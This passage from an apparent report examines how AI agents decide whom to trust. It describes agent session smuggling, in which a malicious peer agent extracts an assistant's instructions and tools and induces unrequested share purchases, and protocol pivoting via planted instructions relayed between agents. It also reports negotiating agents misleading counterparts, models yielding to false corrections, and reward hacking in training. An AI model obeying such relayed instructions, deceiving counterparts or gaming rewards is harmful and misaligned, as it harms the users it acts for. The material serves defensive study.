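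The constitution also says that if an agent without the authority to approve an action relays an approval, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved, rather than as the approval itself. Authority cannot expand as one agent passes it to another. Under this rule, the "GO" that one agent posted during the Hugging Face break-in would not have authorised anything.

These documents describe how the developers want a model to behave, but the model may not always behave that way. OpenAI already had a rule against obeying tool outputs when it released GPT-5, yet INFUSE's attacks compromised GPT-5 in about a quarter of runs. The rules are also much clearer about which commands to obey than about which claims to believe. "Reasonable good faith" is a sensible attitude towards a colleague, but it doesn't help a purchasing agent decide whether to believe a stranger who quotes $40,000 for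 the pumps.

### Proof of identity

Ranking senders by role is useful only if the agent knows who sent a message, but anyone can write "this is the finance department". A digital signature lets the agent check such a claim. The sender computes the signature from the message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed that exact message.

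Current agent systems rely on two main protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) calls it a de facto standard for this. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced, lets agents delegate tasks to one another. An A2A agent publishes a card that describes its provider and abilities, and the provider can sign the card so that others can detect forgeries.

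MCP did not originally require servers to check who was calling. Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* describes a scan that found 1,862 servers with no authentication, which gave any outsider the same access as the agent. The rules have since become stricter. According to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*, the July 28, 2026 release more explicitly follows the established web standards OAuth 2.0, which lets a program use an account within set limits, and OpenID Connect, which confirms who has logged in. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not meet the newer requirements.

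Even perfect authentication is weak evidence of honesty. If fraudulent sellers sign their messages as often as honest ones do, a signature should not change the purchasing agent's trust. A credential is stronger evidence when it is hard for fraudsters to get. Suppose 90 percent of honest sellers have one and only 30 percent of fraudulent sellers do. The credential then triples the odds that a seller is honest, which raises the agent's trust from 0.6 (odds of 1.5 to 1) to about 0.82 (odds of 4.5 to 1), just enough for it to pay for the pumps in advance.

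A signature doesn't show that the sender is competent or that its owner approved the message. A thief may have copied the key, or an attacker may have manipulated the agent that holds it. A stable identity does let recipients track a sender's past behavior, although a sender with a bad record can try to return under a new name.

### Limits on what a message can trigger

Permissions limit the harm when an agent believes or obeys the wrong sender. If ordinary software blocks every payment to an unapproved supplier, even a completely deceived agent cannot send money to one. The block can also make the manufacturer miss genuine offers. When an unapproved supplier makes a genuine offer of pumps for $40,000, the agent has to wait for someone to approve the supplier, and if the offer expires first, the manufacturer loses the $10,000 saving.

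Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues measured a similar tradeoff in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their system, CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. Another model, which cannot use tools, extracts facts from outside text. The software records where each fact came from and checks the developer's policy before passing it to a tool. Text in an email can therefore supply a value, such as a date or an address, but cannot add a step to the program. CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84 percent for a system without them.

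For a company that handles large payments, losing seven percentage points may be acceptable. But the guarantee doesn't cover the accuracy of outside information. If the user asks for the cheapest reliable supplier, the program has to use outside prices and reviews, and the rules about steps and permissions can't identify false ones. An agent allowed to spend $50,000 on pumps could therefore buy bad ones without exceeding its permissions.

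Requiring a person to confirm each important action prevents some of these losses but takes up the person's time. It also works only if the person sees more than the agent's summary, because a summary such as "approved supplier, 20 percent saving" leaves out where each claim came from.

### A hostile peer with valid credentials

An agent may be malicious even if its claimed identity is genuine. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated such an attack in *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2025) and called it agent session smuggling. The attack exploits A2A agents' ability to exchange many messages within one task and remember earlier ones.

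In the demonstration, a user asked a financial assistant for information, and the assistant passed the question to a malicious research agent run by someone else. Before answering, the research agent asked follow-up questions that seemed reasonable, and the assistant revealed its earlier conversation with the user, its instructions and the tools it could use. In another version, the research agent got the assistant to buy shares the user had not asked for. An ordinary user interface would have shown only the original question and the final answer.

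Checking identity would not have stopped this attack, because the assistant was talking to the agent it meant to contact. Unit 42 recommends signed agent cards, which make impersonation harder, but a malicious company can sign its own card. Its other recommendations address the attack more directly by having the assistant compare each new request with the original task and having a person confirm sensitive actions through a separate channel that the other agent cannot influence.

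Unit 42 built both agents itself and reported no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. The assistant had permission to buy shares and answered questions from an agent it had chosen to consult, so the attack did not need a fault in the A2A protocol. Under a correct ranking, the assistant should have ignored the order to buy, because a research agent has no authority over the user's money. The ranking would have helped less with the questions, because an assistant often has to explain its needs to get useful research.

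### A stranger's request from a trusted agent

An honest agent can also carry out an attacker's plan without knowing it. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, uses the term protocol pivoting for attacks that enter through one agent protocol and move into another. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), the preprint that introduced the term, argues that the designers of each protocol assumed it would operate alone. Mohiuddin (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, describes the sequence:

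1. An agent reads content in which an attacker has planted an instruction.
2. The agent follows it and uses an MCP tool to contact an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task to another agent, which gives the request the trust it normally gives the sender.
4. The other agent deals with an outside service in the first agent's name.

The request in the third step is authentic, since the first agent did send it. Infobae, an Argentine news outlet, notes that such attacks are hard to detect because each agent may be doing what its designers intended. The receiving agent needs to establish where a request began, but a signature identifies only the last agent to handle it.

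*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reports that, after Mohiuddin's warnings, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang all fixed the same type of flaw. Their MCP servers accepted an address from an agent and sent a request there without properly checking where it led, so anyone who could influence the agent could make the server contact internal systems. Google's flaw had a severity rating of 8.0 out of 10. At JPMorgan, one tool accepted only addresses on an approved list, but another tool on the same server would fetch any address, so the restriction gave little protection.

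Much of this account comes from Mohiuddin himself, although a public advisory confirms the Google flaw and credits him with finding it. He considers the problem structural because organisations that share neither code nor owners made the same mistake. The repeated discoveries suggest that the mistake is easy to make, but they don't show how common it is, since one researcher was looking for this particular flaw. The repairs concern only the second step, in which a server trusts whatever address an agent supplies, so they don't establish that an attacker could have completed the whole sequence in any of these systems.

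#### The objection that it is ordinary prompt injection

Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers protocol pivoting essentially a kind of prompt injection, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* ("AI agents can pass malicious commands to each other through MCP"). He is right about how the attack begins, because it would fail if the first agent ignored the planted instruction. A server that fetches unchecked addresses is also an old problem in web security.

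Relaying a request through another agent can still get it past a defence. A model trained with Meta-SecAlign ignores commands in the input role, but the second agent may receive the request in the user's role, from an agent it is supposed to serve. Ranking the roles correctly would then lead it to obey. Lupinacci and colleagues' experiment shows the practical risk, since some models resisted commands in a document but obeyed another agent.

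One remedy is to give a relayed request no more authority than its least trusted source. If a request to pay an invoice began in a stranger's email, it should keep the email's low authority no matter how many company agents pass it on. Claude is meant to reason this way under Anthropic's rule about relayed approvals, and CaMeL uses software to track where information came from. Doing the same across companies is harder, because every agent in the chain would have to report the origin accurately, and a manipulated agent may not.

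### False claims within the rules

Suppose the purchasing agent ranks every message correctly, verifies the seller's identity and can pay only approved suppliers. An approved supplier writes that its new pumps last twice as long as the old ones and recommends switching. This claim may be false even though the message contains no order, the signature is valid and the purchase is within the agent's permissions.

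Meta-SecAlign's training doesn't help when a supplier sends false figures, and it could make the problem slightly worse. Even if the training works perfectly, the model will refuse the supplier's commands but still use its figures.

TRACER, the training method of Mishra and colleagues, addresses some false claims. It rewards a model for keeping a correct answer when outside evidence is invalid and for correcting a wrong answer when the evidence is valid. Some attacks presented a false answer to a mathematics problem as already verified, and training reduced their success rate from 54.5 to 3.4 percent. But the researchers knew the right answer to every problem, and the attack success rate counted only problems the model had already solved. Nobody can label every claim a supplier might make as true or false, and the purchasing agent can't calculate how long a pump will last from the message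 alone.

Rules about role, identity and permission can determine in advance who may give an agent commands, but not whether the agent should believe what a sender says. For example, whether it should believe a pump supplier's claims about its products depends on what the supplier knows and what it gains from the sale.

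## Judging a sender by its motives

A purchasing agent that has never dealt with a supplier has no record to judge it by, but it usually knows something about what the supplier wants. A seller profits from a sale, and an adviser on a marketplace may earn a commission. The agent can therefore consider how likely the sender would be to write the same message if it were false. If a supplier would praise its pumps whether or not they were good, the praise is no evidence of their quality.

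### What an interested sender can credibly say

Suppose a new supplier has inspected the manufacturer's 100 pumps and knows how many need replacing. The agent doesn't know, and considers every number equally likely. It wants to replace the right number, while the supplier wants to sell five more. If the agent believed the supplier's report, a supplier that found 40 worn pumps would report 45. The agent could subtract five from every report, but a supplier that expected this would report 50.

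Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what such a sender can still convey. The sender observes a state θ and sends a message that costs nothing, and the receiver then chooses an action *a* that affects them both. In the standard example, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the losses are

receiver's loss = (θ − *a*)²

sender's loss = (θ + *b* − *a*)²

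The sender's bias *b* is 0.05 in the pump example. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains θ. The receiver then chooses the midpoint of that interval.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, derives where the intervals begin and end. A sender exactly on the boundary θₙ between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, so the action it wants, θₙ + *b*, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. This gives

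θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4*b*

Each interval is therefore longer than the one before it by 4*b*. If the first has length ℓ, then *N* intervals have a total length of *N*ℓ + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, *N* intervals fit only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

With *b* = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the supplier can send at most three distinct messages.

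| What the supplier in effect reports | Pumps that need replacing | Pumps the agent replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 0 to 13 | 7 |
| Some | 13 to 47 | 30 |
| Many | 47 to 100 | 73 |

A supplier that found 13 worn pumps would like to sell 18, which is about as far from 7 as from 30, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. "Few" is the most precise of the three reports because the supplier would rather not make it. Although the messages are vague, they remove 81 percent of the agent's expected squared error. An agent that ignored the supplier because of its bias would lose that entire reduction.

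If the supplier wanted to sell 25 more pumps than necessary, *b* would be 0.25. The left side would then be 1 for two intervals, which is too large, so only one interval would be left. With that bias or any larger one, the agent should ignore the supplier's message and replace 50 pumps. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) restates Crawford and Sobel's result that a sender can convey everything it knows only if *b* is zero. In this model, the agent should take a sender's figure at face value only when their interests coincide, however competent the sender is.

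The result depends on the sender being able to exaggerate slightly. Wolitzky notes that a biased sender may tell the whole truth if the possible states are far enough apart. For instance, if the pumps wore out and had to be replaced in banks of 20, a supplier that wanted to sell five more than the buyer needed would not claim that an extra bank was worn, because it would overshoot its own target by 15.

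A seller can also be credible about one question and not another. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and earns the same from selling either. It can't credibly say that both are excellent, but it has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the probability of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, so both sides gain. Similarly, if a supplier makes the same profit on two pumps, the purchasing agent could believe its advice on which one to buy while ignoring its advice to buy one at all.

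Crawford and Sobel's intervals describe the most that self-interested parties can communicate. Their model always has another equilibrium, in which the sender writes anything at all and the receiver ignores it, and an agent meeting a stranger cannot be sure which equilibrium applies. People also depart from the theory. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) cites experiments in which human senders revealed more than the theory predicts and others in which receivers gave biased messages too much weight. Language models may behave differently from both people and the theory. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses the maximum number of intervals as a benchmark for them, because a biased adviser whose messages distinguish more intervals reveals more than any equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model allows.

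### Weighing incentives against goodwill

Crawford and Sobel's receiver knows the sender's bias. With a stranger, an agent has to estimate it from what the stranger stands to gain and how much the stranger cares about the manufacturer. Oktar and colleagues, who had studied how referral bonuses affect trust in a recommended credit card, developed a model of how to do this. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* describes a speaker who weighs two rewards:

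joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's own reward

The speaker's goodwill λ runs from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The speaker assumes that a naive listener will act on the advice, and makes each possible recommendation with a probability proportional to exp(*β* × expected joint reward). The constant *β* determines how reliably the speaker chooses the recommendation with the higher reward. A vigilant listener works backwards from the advice, considering how likely this speaker would be to give it if it were good and if it were bad.

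Suppose an adviser can recommend a new pump supplier or the regular one, and the purchasing agent at first thinks each is equally likely to be the better choice. The better choice is worth 1 to the manufacturer and the other is worth 0. The adviser may earn a commission, worth 1 to it, if the manufacturer switches. If *β* is 5 and the naive listener always follows the advice, an adviser with goodwill of 0.3 and no commission recommends the new supplier 82 percent of the time when it is better and 18 percent of the time when it is worse, which raises the agent's trust from 0.5 to 0.82 when the adviser recommends it. With a commission, the same adviser recommends the new supplier 99 percent of the time when it is better and 88 percent when it is worse, so the agent's trust rises only to 0.53.

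| Adviser's goodwill (λ) | Trust with no commission | Trust with a commission |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Paying for the pumps in advance requires trust of more than 0.8. The agent should therefore follow the less caring adviser only when that adviser earns no commission, and the more caring adviser whether or not it earns one.

People's judgements resemble the model's predictions. In an experiment with 626 American adults, participants rated recommendations of a credit card, a house or a medicine while the researchers varied who gave the advice and what that person would earn. Across the 16 combinations in each scenario, the average ratings correlated with the predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. However, subtracting the incentive from the goodwill predicted individual ratings about as well, so this experiment alone doesn't show that people reason as the model does.

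A second experiment, with 555 adults, separated the two explanations by linking the recommender's reward to the listener's. For example, the recommender had to split the referral bonus with the person who signed up for the card. Larger bonuses made participants more confident in the advice, as the model predicts, whereas the subtraction rule's predictions correlated negatively with the average ratings in all three scenarios. The researchers excluded 83 people who had not understood that the rewards were linked, so the result applies to listeners who grasp the incentives. A commission is therefore not always a reason for the purchasing agent to doubt advice, since a marketplace adviser that is paid only after the pumps pass inspection has a reason to recommend good ones.

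### Do language models weigh motives?

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models against the vigilance model in three experiments. The first tested whether models distinguish advice from information that nobody meant them to see. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a blurred picture contained. They then saw either another player's advice or that player's actual answer, which they had "spied", and could revise their estimates. Both models moved further towards spied answers than towards advice, as people do. They also moved further when the players shared a reward than when they competed.

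The models became more trusting when they wrote out their reasoning first. In three of four cases, they moved more than 60 percent of the way towards the other player's number. People moved 34 percent of the way when the number was given as advice and 37 percent when they had spied on it.

In the second experiment, ten models judged the recommendations from Oktar and colleagues' study. The judgments of four large models without built-in reasoning, including GPT-4o, had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 with the vigilance model. The correlations were about 0.7 for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, and between 0.29 and 0.61 for three small models. The reasoning models' results may be noisier because they answered each question 10 times, whereas most others answered 40 times. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it received the advice itself and −0.14 when it was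 helping a user who had received it. This difference is worrying because a purchasing agent always acts for someone else.

These correlations measure only consistency, because Wu and colleagues calculated the predictions for each model from its own ratings of the speakers' goodwill and incentives. A model that rated every stranger's goodwill as highly as a close friend's could fit the predictions perfectly and still follow far too much advice.

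The third experiment used 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rated the quality of each product, how much the channel gained from the deal and how trustworthy the channel was. The correlations between their ratings and the vigilance model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence asking the LLMs to consider the channel's intentions and incentives, the correlations rose to between 0.03 and 0.31. The ratings fitted the vigilance model better on short segments than on long ones, which suggests that other details in the segments affected the ratings.

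The weak fit may have explanations other than the advertisements fooling the models. Every channel in the sample had a paid sponsor, so motives probably varied less than in an experiment comparing a stranger with a romantic partner, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation. The models may also have judged the products partly by what the segments said about them, which is sensible but isn't part of the vigilance model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that information about competence may have had this effect. All the models they tested are now old, and since the reasoning models did worse than the large ones without reasoning, it is hard to predict how current models would do.

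### Bargaining with an obvious motive

In bargaining, each side knows what the other wants. A buyer and a seller both gain from a deal but want different prices, so each should put little trust in what the other says about the worst price it would accept. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested whether agents behave accordingly. In one negotiation, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price.

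Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargained against copies of themselves over ten cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some negotiations, one side knew both sides' limits, while the other knew only its own limit and a likely range for its opponent's. GPT-5.2, one of the five models, then rated the informed side's honesty and the uninformed side's credulity from 0 to 4. A credulity score of 2 meant the agent evaluated claims critically, and a score of 3 meant it tended to trust them.

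The informed agents scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, which means they mostly misled without lying outright. The uninformed agents scored between 2.3 and 2.7 for credulity, compared with 1.4 to 2.1 when neither side knew the other's limit. Agents were somewhat more trusting when the other side had the greater advantage.

This trust did not cost them money. In all five models, the uninformed side took between 58 and 70 percent of the gains from trade, although game theory predicts that the informed side should take most of them. At one point Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the prices to concessions by credulous agents, but their own figures show that the informed agents conceded more. Their later explanation, that the false claims were not convincing enough to move the price, fits better. The uninformed side's opening offers did move it, perhaps because an offer contains no claim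 that the other side could doubt.

Training for profit made agents more dangerous to bargain with. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward based only on its own gains. Trained sellers' honesty fell by up to 0.72 points, and in one version the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. When one model was trained to play both roles, its messages could stay almost as bland as before while its offers went past what the other side could afford. An agent that only examined the seller's claims would have missed this, but ordinary software that rejects any price above the buyer's limit would have stopped it.

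### Misleading with true statements

A sender with something to hide can mislead without lying. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. Checking each statement cannot expose the omission, because every statement is true.

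Suppose a supplier has sold a new pump to ten customers. If the pump is good, eight of them are satisfied, and if it is bad, three are. The purchasing agent thinks the pump is equally likely to be good or bad, and asks for three references. The supplier names three satisfied customers, and the agent confirms with them that they are satisfied.

A credulous agent treats the three references as a random sample. The probability of drawing three satisfied customers at random is 56/120 if the pump is good and 1/120 if it is bad. The references therefore multiply the odds that the pump is good by 56, and the agent's trust rises from 0.5 to 0.98. But a supplier that chooses its references can find three satisfied customers whether the pump is good or bad, so the agent should have kept its trust at 0.5.

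The agent would learn more by choosing three names itself from a complete customer list, or by asking for four references, since a supplier of bad pumps has only three to offer. It can also draw conclusions from what the supplier omits. If the supplier could name as many satisfied customers as it liked, the supplier of a good pump would probably have named eight, so stopping at three is a bad sign. Fang and colleagues' simulated listeners resist slanted messages by considering what else the speaker could have said. They recover the truth more accurately than credulous listeners, even from speakers who only want to persuade, but learn more slowly. Fang and colleagues did not test language models.

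Economists have studied the same problem in models where senders can withhold information but not lie, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains. If the receiver knows what evidence the sender has and assumes the worst about anything missing, the sender does best to reveal everything, because the receiver will judge an omission more harshly than the truth. The purchasing agent rarely knows what evidence the supplier has. It may not know that the supplier has ten customers, for example, and so take three good references for the full set.

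### Telling a correction from pressure

Sometimes honest and dishonest senders write exactly the same thing. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in this situation. Each model answered a question, and a simulated user then told it to change its answer. The user was right only if the model's first answer was wrong. The user never gave an argument, so the model couldn't infer the user's motive from the wording and could do little except re-examine the question.

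Basta and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. *H* is the share of cases in which the model gives way to a user who is right, and *F* the share in which it gives way to one who is wrong:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Discrimination, *d′*, is higher when a model accepts corrections mainly from users who are right, and *c* is negative when it readily accepts them from everyone. A model that accepts 80 percent of valid corrections and 25 percent of false ones has a *d′* of about 1.5 and a *c* near zero. One that accepts 95 percent of valid corrections and 80 percent of false ones has a *d′* of 0.8 and a *c* of about −1.2. The second model accepts more valid corrections mostly because it accepts most corrections, whether valid or false.

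OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro were best at telling when the user was right and when the user was wrong, with a *d′* (a measure of this ability) between 1.5 and 1.8. They gave in to a wrong user at most 25 percent of the time, compared with 53 to 81 percent for three Ministral models and at least 96 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. The questions used when the user was right differed from those used when the user was wrong. One set may have been harder, which may have affected *d′*.

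Forceful wording made little difference, and the GPT-6 models gave way less often when the user's appeals were stronger. Citing a textbook the model couldn't consult had more effect, and made five of the seven models more likely to give way. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real ones could have used them to better tell the two cases apart. But the citations made four models worse at this.

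Basta and colleagues then told three models to change an answer only for a reason that held up on re-examination. When a user falsely claimed authority, this reduced how often Llama gave way from 97 to 11 percent, but when the user was right, it also reduced the rate from 99 to 38 percent. Only Llama got reliably better at telling right corrections from wrong ones. GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to accept any correction, much as Pradhan and Goley's checklist made some models discount valid statistics along with impossible ones.

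The models did much better when they had a rule and a fact to apply it to. In a second study, they worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account only after the system confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never made an unauthorised change in 960 conversations each. These five included Llama, which had abandoned almost any correct answer under pressure. Ministral 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, and the user had claimed authority in 45 of those 58.

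### When the sender hides its interest

The simplest vigilance model assumes that the listener knows what the speaker gains. If the listener doesn't know, it can average over the possibilities. Suppose the purchasing agent thinks an adviser with goodwill of 0.3 has a 50% chance of earning a commission. Its trust in the recommendation is then 0.63, so it declines to pay in advance. That is too little trust if the adviser earns no commission, when the advice deserves 0.82, and too much if the adviser does earn one, when it deserves 0.53.

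Asking the adviser about its interest may not help, because an adviser with a secret commission can easily write "I earn nothing from this" and has every reason to do so. Sources the adviser doesn't control, such as the marketplace's published commission rates or a register of company owners, are better evidence. A contract that makes the adviser's payment depend on the pumps passing inspection would help more, because it changes the adviser's interest and the agent no longer has to guess it.

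The agent may also check for the wrong motive. A supplier that says only a few pumps need replacing seems to be arguing against its own profit, and such a message is precise and credible in Crawford and Sobel's model. But a fraudster that plans to take an advance payment and disappear doesn't care whether the count of worn pumps is accurate. It can report the count truthfully to appear honest, or send several sound tips before the fraudulent one. Until the money is due, its messages can be identical to an honest supplier's.

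## Learning whom to trust from past dealings

A fraudster can write the same messages as an honest supplier, but a purchasing agent that has dealt with a sender before may also have a record of how that sender's earlier messages turned out. To learn from this experience, the agent records each message and its sender, later finds out whether the message was accurate and well meant, and updates its trust in the sender. It gives older evidence less weight because senders can change. The stored messages and outcomes are the sender's track record.

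### From a track record to a number

Suppose a peer has sent the agent eight tips and all of them were good. The agent should not conclude that the ninth is certain to be good too. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a way of scoring such records that researchers still use, and some negotiating agents built on language models have adopted it. After *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones,

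trust = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Eight good outcomes give 9/10, or 0.90. A stranger with no record gets 1/2.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that each of the sender's messages is good with the same unknown probability θ, and that before any dealings every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A record of *r* good and *s* bad messages then has probability θʳ(1 − θ)ˢ. Weighting each value of θ by this probability produces a curve called a beta distribution, and the average of θ under that curve is the trust score. For eight good outcomes, the average is

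∫ θ × θ⁸ dθ / ∫ θ⁸ dθ = (1/10) / (1/9) = 0.90

The width of the curve shows how firm the estimate is. A sender with one good outcome and one bad one scores 0.5, and so does a sender with 100 of each. But the standard deviation is 0.22 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. One more good outcome would raise the first score to 0.6 and leave the second almost unchanged.

Paying for the pumps in advance requires a trust score above 0.8. A sender with no bad tips passes 0.8 after four good ones, when its score is 5/6, or about 0.83. A sender with one bad tip needs eight good ones, and each further bad tip adds four to the number needed.

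An agent that knows its marketplace can choose a better starting value than the arbitrary 0.5. If seven in ten messages there are accurate and well meant, it can use (*r* + 1.4) / (*r* + *s* + 2), which starts strangers at 0.7 and gives a sender with eight good outcomes and no bad ones a score of 0.94. The starting value matters less as a sender's record grows.

### Forgetting

ElSalamouny (2009) points out that the beta model treats θ as fixed. But a supplier may change owners, or an attacker may take over its agent. A common remedy is to multiply both counts by a factor below 1 before adding each new outcome, so that older outcomes count for less.

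Suppose a peer sends 20 good tips and then only bad ones. Its score falls below 0.5 after 21 bad tips if old tips keep their full weight, but after six with a forgetting factor of 0.9.

Forgetting also limits how much trust a sender can earn. With a factor of 0.9, the count of good outcomes can't exceed 10, so even a perfect record can't bring trust above 11/12, or about 0.92. Under this limit, Coleman's banker, who needed to be almost 98 percent sure of his client, could never have become that sure from past dealings alone. A factor closer to 1 raises the limit but makes the agent slower to notice a change. The best choice depends on how often senders change, which the agent seldom knows.

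### Reports from other agents

An agent with little experience of a supplier can ask others who have dealt with it. Jøsang writes in *Trust and Reputation Systems* that such systems should help people judge a service before they depend on it and let serious providers show how reliable they are. The second purpose matters to an honest new supplier offering pumps for $40,000, because the agent could not otherwise tell it from a fraud.

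FIRE, a model that researchers developed in the 2000s, combines four kinds of evidence:

- the agent's own dealings with the sender
- the relationship between them, such as belonging to the same company
- reports from witnesses that have dealt with the sender
- references that the sender itself collects from past partners and presents

The references are easy to obtain, but a sender can leave out the bad ones, so an unreliable sender with a few good references can look trustworthy.

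TRAVOS, a model from the same period, extends the beta approach to witnesses that may be wrong or dishonest. The agent asks witnesses about a sender only if its own record is too thin for a confident estimate. It judges each witness by how senders behaved after the witness gave similar reports about them. If a witness praised several suppliers that then failed to deliver, the agent gives little weight to its praise for the next one.

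In a simplified version, suppose the purchasing agent has had two good dealings with a supplier, which gives a trust of 0.75, and a witness reports ten more good ones. If the agent counts the ten in full, trust rises to 13/14, or 0.93. If the witness's past accuracy justifies counting each reported dealing as only 0.3 of a dealing, trust rises to 6/7, or 0.86. If the witness's reports are worthless, trust stays at 0.75 and the agent doesn't pay in advance.

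This check works only when the agent has itself dealt with senders that the witness described. On a large marketplace, where most parties deal with each other only once, there may be few such senders.

### Whether language models use a track record

The beta formula needs counts of good and bad outcomes. An agent built on a language model may instead receive a transcript of past dealings and have to judge from it whom to trust. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Epistemic Context Learning* that models do this badly, even after training that should have taught them to do it well.

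In one experiment, small models answered mathematics and programming questions with the help of two peers. Each model saw a transcript of five earlier rounds in which one peer had always been right and the other always wrong. Both peers continued this pattern on the new question. In some versions, the peers gave only their answers to the new question, and in others they also gave their reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewarded the models for correct final answers.

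A model could have scored 100 percent by using the history to identify and copy the reliable peer, but Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-3B scored between 73.0 and 86.5 percent after training. Zhou and colleagues then tried two variations of the test. In one, the peers swapped roles on the new question, so the one with the good record was wrong. In the other, both peers were wrong.

| Questions and help from peers | Normal test | Reliability reversed | Both peers wrong |
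|---|---|---|---|
| Math500, answers only | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Math500, answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| LiveCode, answers only | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| LiveCode, answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |

If the model had relied on the record, its accuracy would have collapsed when the roles were reversed. Accuracy barely changed when the peers showed their reasoning, which suggests that the model chose whichever argument looked better. It dropped somewhat more when the peers gave only their answers, so the record may have had a slight influence. However, all the Math500 scores are multiples of 1/37, so the test may have had as few as 37 questions, and the fall from 86.5 to 81.1 percent would then be a difference of two questions.

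When both peers were wrong, the model trained with peers solved 5.4 percent of the Math500 questions, compared with 64.9 percent for a version of the same model trained to work alone. It had therefore mostly stopped working out answers for itself. During training, one of its two peers had always been right, so it could do well by choosing between their answers.

### Profiling peers before answering

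Zhou and colleagues' remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, splits the task into two stages. In the first, the model receives only the history and writes a profile of each peer's reliability. In the second, it receives this profile in place of the history, along with the new question and the peers' answers. Because the model writes the profile before receiving those answers, its assessment of the peers' reliability can't depend on how convincing the answers sound.

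The split helped even without training. When the peers gave their reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 56.7 to 67.6 percent on Math500 and from 66.2 to 74.3 percent on LiveCode.

Zhou and colleagues then added another reward to the model's training. At the end of the first stage, the model had to name the most trustworthy peer, and it earned 1 point for naming the reliable one and 0 for the other. They also tried this reward in ordinary one-stage training.

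| Training of Qwen 2.5-3B | Math500, answers only | Math500, with reasoning | LiveCode, answers only | LiveCode, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, reward for the answer | 73.0% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| One stage, with naming reward added | 62.2% | 75.7% | 55.4% | 82.4% |
| Two stages, reward for the answer | 75.7% | 94.6% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| Two stages, with naming reward added | 81.1% | 100% | 89.2% | 100% |

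The naming reward improved two-stage training, but in one-stage training it lowered accuracy below the level reached without it. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without learning what the reward was meant to teach. In one-stage training, the model could see the peers' current answers before naming anyone. The reliable peer was also right about the current question, so the model could earn the reward by naming whoever seemed right, without consulting the history. This explains why the reward did not teach the model to use a track record. It is less clear why accuracy fell, since a model that correctly guesses who is right should also get the answer right.

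#### Tests with persuasive liars

The main tests were harder. Each model had four peers, five rounds of history and questions from either MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, or GPQA, which covers advanced science. In the adversarial version, one language model wrote all four peers' messages. One peer argued for the right answer and the other three argued for wrong answers, always with complete confidence.

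The table shows results on MMLU-Pro when the agents could read these arguments. The two Qwen models had the two-stage training with the naming reward. The others followed the two-stage procedure without training.

| Model | Named the reliable peer | Accuracy without history | Accuracy with profile | With profile, reliability reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
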